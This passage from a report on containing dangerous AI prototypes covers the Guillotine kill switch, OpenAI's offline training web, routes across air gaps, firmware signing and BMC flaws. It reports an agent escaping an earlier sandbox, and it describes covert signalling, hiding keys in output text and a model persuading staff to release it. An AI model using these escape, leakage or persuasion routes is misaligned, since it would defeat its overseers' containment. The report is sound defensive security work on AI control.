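The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. It also exchanges heartbeats, regular signals that show each side is still running, with the control console. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to Offline. A crash on either side or a loose cable between them therefore shuts the model down. This is the safer design, but it will ruin some experiments.

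Seven administrators can also change the level by vote, with three votes needed to tighten it and five to loosen it. If the model wins over four of them, those four cannot loosen the restrictions, and the other three can still tighten them. If it wins over a fifth, it can have the restrictions lifted, and the remaining two cannot reimpose them. The rule also lets any three administrators stop the work. As Mickens and colleagues state it, those three could even order Immolation, but a real laboratory would probably require more votes for an irreversible step.

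At Guillotine's Standard level, the model can use the network through a port, so the system is not air-gapped in normal use. The hypervisor tells other computers that it hosts a potentially dangerous model, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that models cannot work together to improve each other. Guillotine disconnects the cables only at the Offline level, when the power is already off. An air-gapped testbed needs the power on and the outside cables disconnected, which none of the six levels provides.

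The design would need other changes too, because Mickens and colleagues intended it for models that are already trained. It stops the model's cores from changing the memory that holds the weights, but training has to change the weights. A testbed could still use the separate cores, the heartbeats and the voting rule without waiting for the whole design.

### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI's training environment of October 2026 already runs at large scale, but it relies much more on software. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls it an "offline world". OpenAI saved a large number of web pages and indexed them. When a model practises searching, it gets results from this index and opens the saved copies, so it sends no traffic to the live websites. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that OpenAI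 also uses simulated internet environments. These could handle actions that a saved page cannot respond to, such as submitting a form.

The idea has some precedent. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) points to similar environments in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also proposed earlier that AI systems should be able to run offline and isolated from untrusted networks, though its aim was to protect model weights from theft.

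The agent that reached a chatbot on 20 September got out of an earlier version of the offline world, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then strengthened the barriers and resumed training on 1 October.

In the setup Huxiu describes, a program written by a model runs in a container, which limits the files and processes it can touch. The container runs in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, so a program that escapes the container does not yet control the physical server. A hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the server, and firewalls and access permissions restrict what the server can connect to. Models can still use browsers and run code, but the tools, files and services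 available to them depend on the task, and agents can share resources only if they have permission to cooperate.

SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also redrew the network boundaries around the servers so that one compromised workload cannot by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks. This addresses the weakness that the package store had exposed. OpenAI removed other shared services that might be vulnerable, but the stored web is itself a shared service, and OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking it in tests like any other service a model can reach.

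This works like an air gap in some respects, because the tasks do not depend on the live web, OpenAI chooses the pages that models can read, and a request to an outside address should fail. In November OpenAI described network perimeters "that cut the entire cluster off from the internet".

But OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its own test agents found flaws in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. "Cut off" therefore seems to describe what the rules allow rather than a lack of cables. OpenAI says it wants to be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. That wording would still allow narrow connections that OpenAI has authorised, which an air gap would not. Of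 the four arrangements, OpenAI's is the firewalled network with no permitted route out for the model.

OpenAI could probably get closer to an air gap without changing what its models learn. Metrics and logs only need to travel outwards, so a data diode could carry them. A model might hide a message in the metrics, but it would get no reply by that route. Authentication needs two-way traffic, because a service has to confirm who is asking. That service could run inside the boundary, but staff would then have to maintain a second copy of it.

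### What isolation costs

OpenAI only partially isolated its research environments, but it said in August that the stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that many other workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the delays had affected safety research too.

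Help Net Security also reports an estimate that the new monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) it covers. An operator whose monitored models occupy 1,000 accelerators would need about 200 more. An air gap would not remove this overhead, since an isolated prototype still needs monitoring.

Stored data and software also go out of date. A model that learns from saved web pages gets only what they contained on the day someone saved them. If staff import software updates once a month, the laboratory may run for weeks with flaws that others have already fixed, and a prototype with hacking skills may be able to exploit them. More frequent imports shorten this period but create more chances for a mistake at the boundary.

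Isolated tests are also less realistic. A saved shop page cannot take an order, and a simulated shop does only what its designer thought of. A model may also behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are artificial. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* points out that it is unclear how well training on stored pages works compared with training on the live web.

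Gaps in the stored web can be a safety problem as well as a research problem, because missing pages make some tasks impossible and give agents a reason to look for a way out, as happened in September. Before a run, staff should therefore check that the stored pages contain the answer to each task.

Repairs take longer because the manufacturer cannot diagnose faults remotely, and the laboratory should not send back a failed drive that may contain weights. A vetted technician has to come in with approved parts. This is a nuisance for one rack but a serious burden in a large data centre. If each accelerator failed once every five years on average, a rack of 72 would lose one about every 25 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would lose five or six a day.

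### Air-gapping a large data centre

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, isn't sure that air-gapping large data centres would improve security enough to be worthwhile. According to UNN, he argues that research teams would practically have to move into data centres in Iowa or wherever else the machines are, which would be a huge burden for a company that does this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer says that sandboxing a model is harder than outsiders think, because training runs need many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* adds that the engineer still considers the problem tractable.

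OpenAI says in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". It intends to keep access restricted until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would look like. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express.

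These positions are compatible because Adler and the engineer are talking about what researchers need, while OpenAI is talking about what training requires. A model can learn to browse from stored pages, but the people who train it want to work from their offices, with their usual tools, on machines hundreds of miles away. OpenAI's statement rebuts the argument that frontier training depends on the live web, but it doesn't show that a company could run a large cluster with no outside link for its staff.

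A company could extend a closed internal network over dedicated lines to a few secure rooms near its offices, instead of having researchers live beside the machines in Iowa, as Adler describes. Researchers would work in these rooms on computers with no other connection. This would still be costly, and the lines would need encryption and protection along their whole length. Adler also objects that one company would bear the cost while its competitors did not. Mickens and colleagues suggest that the law should require Guillotine-style isolation for the riskiest models and reduce the liability of companies that comply, which would spread the burden more evenly.

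The objection is much weaker for a small testbed. Training a large model can take many thousands of accelerators, but running a few copies takes far fewer, and the finished weights fit on a drive. A company could train in a firewalled environment like OpenAI's and then carry the model into an air-gapped room for its most dangerous tests, such as tests of hacking skill. The air gap would not cover training, which is when the September agent got out. For training at that scale, a firewalled network with very few connections may be the best that companies will accept for now.

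## What can still cross an air gap?

An air gap closes only the network route. The imagined laboratory still has to bring in software and spare parts, and a technician may plug a laptop into the rack to find a fault. A new cooling unit may contain a radio that nobody noticed. Staff talk with the model, read what it writes and eventually carry its repaired program out of the building to use it. The machines also give off heat, sound and radio waves, which someone outside the room might be able to pick up.

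Attackers have used some of these routes for years, while others are known mainly from demonstrations. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary computer security, where the attacker was a person outside the isolated system. An AI prototype would start inside it, so the evidence only partly applies.

### Drives and maintenance laptops

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious software built for isolated networks. All 17 crossed the gap on USB drives, targeted Windows and were used for espionage. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or autorun, a Windows feature that automatically starts a program from a drive.

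Most of them worked through a second infected computer that was online. When an employee plugged a drive into that computer, the software copied itself onto the drive, and the employee carried the drive across the gap. Stolen files came back the same way. In the rarer cases without an online computer, someone on the site apparently did this work for the attackers. About half of the 17 could only send data out, so their operators couldn't give them new commands.

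The survey covers only software that somebody found and made public. Security companies learn about new threats largely from reports their products send over the internet, and isolated machines send none. Several of the 17 had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. USB attacks have continued since the survey. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal, which stole data from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions.

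Stuxnet, sabotage software discovered in 2010, strained the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by reprogramming the industrial controllers that ran them. Engineers often program such controllers from ordinary Windows computers that are not on any network. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that Stuxnet made the last step to these computers on removable drives, although Symantec calls its account of the attack speculation based on the software's features.

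The start of the chain is better documented, because each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody put one infected drive into three computers on the same day. According to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014), these records show that every infection began outside the plant.

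Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis by a specialist in industrial control systems, explains how Stuxnet probably got inside the Natanz plant. The attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but were allowed inside. The contractors eventually connected their laptops and USB sticks to the most critical systems. Langner thinks such unwitting insiders matter much more than the few who turn malicious.

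Stuxnet didn't need a connection to its makers because they had put everything required for the sabotage into the program. When Iran cut off the makers' servers in August 2010, the copies already in place kept running. A data diode that only let data in would therefore not have helped.

Even a simple infection can do serious damage and take a long time to remove. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that an infected flash drive in a US military computer caused "a significant compromise" of classified networks in 2008. According to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), the program, agent.btz, was a variant of a worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk the year before. The Pentagon still took almost 14 months to remove it. During the clean-up, the general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers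 were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

The deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some officers who had worked on the clean-up doubted this, and one told Shachtman that it was unclear whether any information had got out. The secret networks had only very limited connections to the internet, so they were nearly, but not strictly, air-gapped. A testbed with one rack has a large advantage here because its staff can list every machine they own.

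### Equipment and forgotten radios

Harmful changes can also arrive inside equipment. Langner writes that Iran's nuclear programme had received manipulated mechanical and electrical parts before any software attack on it. There is less evidence that attackers have brought software across an air gap this way. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump* covers a newspaper investigation that concluded an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had carried Stuxnet into Natanz on a water pump. Langner replied that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", and earlier reports had pointed to a USB drive.

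An AI laboratory is more exposed than a pump room to firmware altered before delivery, because almost every part it buys contains firmware. It can make a targeted attack harder by choosing units at random from a supplier's general stock, so that an attacker cannot know which unit to alter. It can also replace broken parts instead of sending them out for repair. Neither measure helps if the manufacturer altered every unit.

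New equipment may contain a radio as well. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, counts any transmitter as a radio device, from mobile phones and Wi-Fi to the RFID tags in access cards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for physical security* (2025) also warn about wireless keyboards and infrared devices.

A locker for phones does not keep out every radio, because some people cannot leave their medical devices outside. The Australian Signals Directorate allows a prescribed medical device into secret areas if it has no built-in mobile connection and works without a phone. Its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth must be off "where possible". This is a sensible compromise, but a radio may sometimes be in the room, and the laboratory should know which device contains it and why it is there.

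### Signals that nobody meant to send

Electronic equipment emits radio waves as it works, and these can reveal what it is processing. Malicious software might also deliberately vary a machine's emissions, sound, light or heat to send a message. Researchers regularly demonstrate new ways to do this, and ESET names Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University as one of the most prolific. But ESET found no actual or suspected use of such signals by any of the 17 sets of software, and it advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

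That advice is sound for most organisations, but the survey can't show how often spies use physical signals. It covers malicious software, and someone can listen to a computer's ordinary emissions without installing anything on it. Governments have standards to protect against this, usually called TEMPEST.

A presentation on secure rooms by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists the usual defences. Special doors and metal foil in the walls block radio waves. Filters stop signals from leaving along the power cables, and a non-conducting section in a metal pipe keeps the pipe from acting as an aerial. Builders also separate "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, from "black" equipment, which doesn't. Aerospace Corporation's *PE-19(1)* applies similar rules to spacecraft, where signals might leak between payloads on the same vehicle.

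Distance helps too, since radio signals weaken as they travel. In Australia, organisations must ask for an official assessment before putting a less sensitive system with a radio transmitter within 20 metres of a secret system, according to myctrl.tools' *ISM-0248*. Inside the testbed, staff can also remove radios, speakers and other parts that the prototype doesn't need.

One advantage of shielding is that engineers can measure how much it weakens a signal. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* says that a demanding US specification, NSA 94-106, requires a reduction of up to 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it. The more common US construction rules for secure rooms do not achieve this. A laboratory should therefore ask for the measured reduction rather than rely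 on the word "shielded".

Most laboratories will not need protection at that level. NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a US government catalogue of security controls, includes one against electromagnetic leaks, but Tarleton State University's *PE-19* lists the same control as discretionary for the university's own systems. Whether to use such protection should depend on who might be listening and what they could learn at the rate the data leaks.

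### What a slow leak can carry

The time a leak needs is the size of the secret divided by the speed of the leak. Suppose that a physical signal carries 1,000 bits a second out of the room, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Asset | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | About a quarter of a second |
| Page of plain text | 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits | 24 seconds |
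| Source code | 1 megabyte, or 8 million bits | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits | About 254 years |

In a two-week test, the leak could carry about 151 megabytes, or 0.015% of the weights. Leaking all of them in that time would require 6.6 million bits a second. Even if a thief could compress the weights to a tenth of their size without ruining the model, the transfer would take 25 years at the original speed. A drive that reads and writes one gigabyte a second could copy them in 17 minutes, so a thief will try to carry a drive out.

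A slow leak threatens small secrets, such as passwords, keys, test answers and the few pages that explain a new training method. It can also put the weights at risk indirectly. If a thief has already stolen an encrypted backup of them from somewhere else, the thief needs only the 256-bit key, which would leak in a quarter of a second rather than the 254 years needed for the weights themselves. Keys kept in the room should therefore not work outside it, and the laboratory should replace them after each test. A leaked firmware-signing key would be especially serious.

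A physical signal also needs a receiver within range. A spy can put one in the next room or infect a computer there. A prototype acting alone would have to find a device outside that happened to be listening and could interpret the message. Physical signals are therefore more of a concern for theft than for a prototype acting on the outside world by itself. The prototype could do that more easily through its work, which people intend to use.

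### Results that people carry out

The model in the imagined laboratory repairs a large program, and somebody will want to install the repaired version. If a repair contains a hidden flaw, the staff will carry the flaw across the gap themselves after approving the repair. Stuxnet's makers got their code into isolated systems in a similar way. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an early version spread inside engineers' project files, which people copied to drives or could email to each other as part of their normal work.

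Limiting the size of results prevents the model's weights from leaving but does little to protect small secrets. A one-page report has room for 93 encryption keys, and a model could encode one key in its choice of words while keeping the text normal to read.

The laboratory can make results safer by restricting their form. If the test measures how many faults the model can find, staff need to take out only a number. If they want the repairs, an engineer can read the model's explanation of each fault and write a new repair without copying the model's code. This removes most places to hide something, although the engineer may still follow bad advice. Writing new repairs also takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

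### Can a model talk its way out?

Yudkowsky's two games suggested that a determined person playing an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. There is now much better evidence about how persuasive actual models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or a model. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

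In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in these two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the models' average.

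In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

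Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

The setting was very different from a laboratory. The participants were strangers with almost nothing at stake. They weren't guarding anything and broke no rule by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a technician who connects a cable for a prototype could lose their job. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a model, but laboratory staff would know it was a model and that it might have reasons to mislead them.

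That knowledge may help less than one would hope, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Other differences favour the prototype, because staff may talk with it every day for weeks and it can learn what each of them cares about. Even if the effect fades, a person who has been persuaded for five minutes can still do something irreversible.

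I would not want to read a probability of escape from these numbers.

The experiments measured changes of opinion and small gifts, and none involved asking a person to break a security rule. They still make it reasonable to expect that a capable model could shift a tired reviewer's view of whether a result is safe to take out of the testbed.

A laboratory can limit the length and speed of the prototype's messages to staff, as the researchers did. Experiments support this control, but a model under it is still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The laboratory can also require approval from a second person who has never talked with the prototype and sees only the request and the written rule. If both approvers read the model's own argument, the same text could persuade them both, which would be another common-cause failure.

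### How well the controls work

The import routine described earlier, with its inspection computer, approved list and clean drives, would have stopped much of what ESET found. An unexpected shortcut file would not have been on the list, and stolen data would have had no way out because drives that have touched the rack never leave. Stuxnet would have been harder to stop. A virus scanner would probably have missed it, because its drivers carried valid signatures made with stolen certificates and it had existed for at least a year before the first public report. An infected project file might even have been on the approved list, because the engineers wanted it.

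The Pentagon banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. Shachtman considers banning the drives or switching off autorun a fairly simple way to contain a worm of this type. But the military changed many other things at the same time, so the clean-up doesn't show how much the ban achieved by itself.

| Route | Main controls | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Approved list, inspection, clean drives that never leave | Good for the attacks in ESET's survey, weaker for an infected file that staff want |
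| Maintenance laptops | A laptop that stays in the laboratory | Removes the route that Langner describes, but its updates still have to come in |
| New or repaired equipment | Random purchase, inspection, signed firmware | Little public evidence |
| Forgotten radios | Removal, a device register, searches | Inspectors can confirm removal, but a search may miss a radio that is switched off |
| Approved results | Narrow formats, rewriting by an engineer | Strong for a single number, uncertain for code or advice |
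| Persuasion | Shorter and slower messages, a second approver with no contact | Hackenburg and colleagues tested the message limits, but not in a laboratory and not with a second approver |
| Physical signals | Shielding, distance, filtered power, removal of parts | Engineers can measure the reduction, but no public attack has tested it |

A small laboratory with a limited budget should pay for controls on imports and laptops, and for the review of results, before a shielded room. The order changes if the room holds valuable keys or a foreign intelligence service is a likely opponent. Staff can test the import desk by submitting a harmless file that breaks the rules and seeing whether anyone stops it.

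## What does signed firmware prove?

Staff can inspect the files they carry into the laboratory, but they can't easily inspect the code already stored inside the boards and drives they buy. With signed firmware, each device does part of that inspection itself by checking the signature. A valid signature shows that the firmware was signed with the approved key, but it doesn't prove that the firmware is safe or works correctly, or that only authorized people still control the key.

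### From a fixed key to the operating system

The checks need a starting point that no software on the machine can rewrite. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft NIST standard, calls this starting point a root of trust. The laboratory has to trust it because nothing else on the machine can detect its misbehaviour. It is often a small program in permanent memory, together with a public key. Some devices hold only the key's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the key changes.

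On a typical server, the processor runs this fixed program when the power comes on. The program reads the boot firmware and the public key supplied with it, and compares the key's fingerprint with the one stored in the hardware. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The boot firmware prepares the memory and other hardware, then checks the boot loader, which starts the operating system. The boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel can check its drivers. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust, and a flaw in an early program undermines every later check.

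On most PCs and servers, UEFI Secure Boot checks the boot loader against two lists, one of approved signers and programs and one of forbidden ones. One set of keys authorises changes to these lists, and another key, the Platform Key, authorises changes to that set. According to Microsoft, the computer's manufacturer usually holds the Platform Key. Anyone who obtains its private half can therefore rewrite both lists.

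### Refusing code and recording it

Secure boot refuses to run a program that fails the check. Measured boot refuses nothing, but it records what the machine started. Before a program runs, the one before it computes its fingerprint and sends this to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, new fingerprint)

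A program that starts later can add to this record but can't work backwards to remove an entry. Only a restart clears it.

To read the record, another computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and the recorded value together, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an attacker from reusing a report from an earlier, healthy start. This process is called attestation, and Guillotine's console requires it before loading a model. The checking computer needs a list of expected values. Firmware updates change those values, so staff have to import a new list with each update. In the imagined laboratory, the supervisor could do the checking.

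A laboratory should use both secure boot and attestation. Suppose a technician switches secure boot off to get a new card working and forgets to switch it back on. The rack will now start unsigned code, but the TPM's record will differ from the expected one, and the supervisor can refuse to begin the test. Attestation alone would reveal a harmful program only after it had started.

Signed firmware and attestation prove little about what happens after start-up. If the prototype exploits a flaw in a running driver at noon and changes the program in memory, an attestation report at one o'clock will still show the correct values recorded at start-up that morning. Restarting the rack before every test removes changes that exist only in memory.

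### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the program it covers, so an attacker can replace a repaired program with an older, vulnerable version that the device still accepts. BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, exploited old boot loaders in this way. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), the malware got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 computers before Microsoft revoked the vulnerable signatures.

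Rollback protection closes this route for firmware, because the device remembers the lowest version number it will accept and refuses anything older. Regenscheid suggests that a device might allow an older version only if a person is physically present, which can be established by a button or a jumper on the board but not by a command from a remote console. This suits a testbed, because a prototype that controls all the software on the rack still can't press a button, though it might persuade a technician to do so. Rollback protection also makes a faulty update harder to undo, so staff should try each update on a spare machine first.

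### Who holds the keys

In 2024 the security company Binarly found that hundreds of products relied on a Platform Key meant only for testing. Binarly's *PKFail* traces the key to American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies boot firmware to computer makers. AMI probably expected the makers to replace it. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST" (Binarly, 2025), but many makers shipped it anyway.

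The private half of one such key also became public. Slides from the security conference LABScon (2024) trace it to a GitHub repository created in January 2023 and deleted that May. Candid.Technology reports that Binarly found 22 untrusted keys in almost 900 products, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Not all of these products used the leaked key, but Binarly estimates that the leak affected millions of machines. People later uploaded more than 10,000 firmware images to Binarly's free checking service, and 791 of them, including firmware for medical devices and voting machines, contained an untrusted key, according to TechSpot. The uploads weren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of all computers has the problem.

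Secure Boot would have appeared to work normally on these machines, because it was correctly checking signatures, but against a list that an outsider could change. A laboratory should therefore check which Platform Key a machine contains, as well as whether Secure Boot is on. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, advises owners to update the firmware and points to a tool for replacing the test keys.

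Fixing a signing key's fingerprint in the hardware keeps attackers from substituting their own key, but it also makes a stolen key much harder to replace. In 2023 an extortion group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI, including private keys. According to slides from RSAC (2025), a security conference, the stolen keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the boot firmware, affected more than 100 MSI devices. The security company Binarly was still finding affected firmware in 2025, partly because owners can't easily change the fingerprint.

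A laboratory can depend less on the manufacturer by also requiring its own approval for each update. Regenscheid distinguishes an authentic update, which really comes from the manufacturer, from an authorised one, which the owner has agreed to install. The laboratory can record its agreement by adding a second signature. It would keep the signing key in an offline hardware module that signs files without revealing the key, and might require three of five staff members to approve each use. A thief would then need three people's credentials, and the laboratory could lose two sets and still sign updates. The three approvals add little if all the approvers rely on the same mistaken test report. If a device can't check the second signature, the import desk has to check it.

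### Protect, detect and recover

Even good key custody can fail, so the standard SP 800-193 (NIST, 2018) also covers what happens after firmware has changed. Its three principles are to protect firmware and important settings from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and restore a good copy.

The draft defines three levels for a whole machine based on these principles. A "Protected" machine prevents unauthorised changes to all its critical devices but may be unable to repair them. A "Recoverable" one can detect and repair corruption, and a "Resilient" one meets all the requirements. A machine doesn't reach a level if any essential device doesn't meet that level's requirements.

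Genuine firmware can behave badly with the wrong settings. Regenscheid's examples include the order in which a computer tries its start-up drives and the Secure Boot rules. The manufacturer's signature on the code may not cover settings that an administrator can change, so a laboratory has to record and check them separately.

Recovery is especially useful in a testbed because Babcock and colleagues require staff to restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test. Without a network, staff need to keep a good copy of the firmware in the room. Automatic recovery is fast, but it can reinstall the vulnerable version that the attacker just exploited. Regenscheid also warns that overwriting firmware can destroy evidence. After a suspected violation, staff should save a copy of the altered firmware before repairing anything, even if this delays the test.

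### The firmware inside an AI server

A computer can have tens or even hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, according to Regenscheid. The main ones in an AI server are:

| Part | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | Interfere with the model's work or help an attack spread to other parts |
| Network cards | Copy or change data as it passes between machines |
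| Drives and their controllers | Change or leak stored data |
| Power supplies and fans, in some models | Shut the server down or let it overheat |
| Programmable chips on the main board | Leave the server permanently unable to start |
| Remote-management controller | Control the server without using its operating system |

Secure Boot on the main processor doesn't check the firmware in every component. A drive may have its own processor and chain of trust, and some simpler parts can't check their own firmware and need another device to do it. A server with eight accelerators, eight network cards, eight drives and four power supplies has 28 parts to check, not counting fans. Buyers should ask for a list of these parts and how each one's firmware is verified, because "secure boot" on a data sheet may refer only to the main processor.

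The remote-management controller, or BMC, matters most to a kill switch. It is a small separate computer on the server's main board that lets administrators repair, start and stop the server remotely. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* explains that it works even when the server is off. If the kill switch sends a command to the BMC, altered BMC firmware could ignore the command, falsely report that the server is off, or start it again later. The corridor switch should therefore cut all power to the rack, including the standby power that keeps the BMC running.

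Attackers have already exploited a flaw in these controllers. CVE-2024-54085, made public in March 2025, lets an attacker bypass the login check in AMI's MegaRAC SPx firmware. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) lists its severity as 10 out of 10. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and Censys cites a report that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

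The number of affected products is unclear. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) identifies them by firmware version, listing 12.x versions before 12.7 and 13.x versions before 13.5. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's entry, links to a news story that refers to thousands of servers.

The flaw was in AMI's own firmware, so the firmware would have passed a signature check. The air gap doesn't help either, because the prototype is already on the server. Staff should put the BMC on a separate network and turn off any connection they don't need between it and the server's operating system.

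### Machines that never go online

Air-gapped machines also miss updates to the list of signatures they should no longer accept. An isolated rack will keep accepting a revoked boot loader until staff install the new list. Staff may also need to install new certificates, which the machines use to recognise approved signers.

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates have caused this problem. According to Windows Latest, they expire on three dates in 2026: 24 June for the certificate that authorizes changes to the approved and forbidden lists, 27 June for the one that covers other companies' boot software, and 19 October for the one that covers Windows' own boot loader. Microsoft began replacing them with 2023 certificates well before these dates.

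Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says machines that miss the change will still start, operate normally and install ordinary Windows updates. But they can't receive new protections for the start-up process, including revocations and repairs to the Windows boot manager. AlmaLinux's *UEFI Secure Boot* explains that firmware doesn't check at start-up whether a certificate has expired. Existing signatures stay valid, but Microsoft can't use the expired certificates to sign anything new.

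The effects may therefore appear only much later, for example when staff install a new network card whose start-up code has only a 2023 signature. A rack without the new certificates would not run that code. Microsoft advises against turning Secure Boot off to get around this, because doing so removes the protection against malicious boot software. Staff may still be tempted. One administrator, who looks after six servers up to 90 miles apart, wrote under a Microsoft post that turning it off sounded like the best route.

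An ordinary computer that has been offline for months gets the new Secure Boot certificates when it reconnects, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026), but an air-gapped machine never reconnects. Windows servers don't get them automatically even when online, although hardware certified for Windows Server 2025 already has them, according to RoySasabe's *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (2026). For air-gapped machines, Microsoft offers only "limited support", consisting of recommended methods and data from its wider rollout.

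Staff can still install the certificates by hand. Microsoft (2026) told an administrator with offline machines that the monthly update packages can install them on some computers, and that staff can also start the installation through system settings. On another Microsoft forum page, an administrator who could update air-gapped servers only once a year reported success on physical machines but intermittent failures on virtual ones. That report is a good reason to test both kinds of machine before updating the whole laboratory, although one person's experience can't establish a failure rate.

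A laboratory that missed the deadline can still install the new certificates after the old ones expire, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025). The document also says that a machine won't start if Windows has switched to a boot manager with a 2023 signature and someone then resets the firmware to defaults that lack the new Windows certificate. Laboratories that reset their hardware between tests could easily run into this problem, so they should first install firmware with updated defaults and keep an approved recovery drive in the room.

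The same change affects the many AI servers that run Linux, because Microsoft also signs shim, a small program that starts Linux under Secure Boot. Red Hat has released versions of shim with both old and new signatures, so a machine with either certificate can start them.

A laboratory could also install its own Platform Key and sign its own boot loader. This would make it less dependent on Microsoft's schedule, but it would have to protect the key and maintain the lists itself. It would still need to trust the start-up code on its add-in cards. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a separate 2023 certificate for that code, so an owner can trust the cards without trusting other companies' boot loaders.

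### Signed model weights

Staff can sign a model's weights the same way they sign firmware, and the rack can check the signature before it loads them. This would show that the model running is the one staff tested. Changing even one weight invalidates the signature, so a retrained model needs a new signature.

A signature doesn't show that firmware is correct or safe, or that a model behaves well. If someone planted a harmful behaviour during training, or the model learned one by itself, the signed model will still have it. Stuxnet's makers needed stolen certificates, but a model may do something nobody wanted even when its signers are honest and the key is secure.

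A model with the same weights may act differently if someone changes its instructions, gives it a new tool or lets it run for longer. Staff should sign these settings together with the weights, so that the approval covers the set-up they tested. During training the weights keep changing, so staff can sign only the copies they save along the way.

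## What can a hardware watchdog detect, and what does it miss?

Signed firmware and attestation check what software the rack starts, while a watchdog checks that the software is still running. The watchdog has a counter that runs down at a steady rate, and each pulse from healthy software returns the counter to its starting value. If the counter reaches zero, the watchdog resets or stops the machine.

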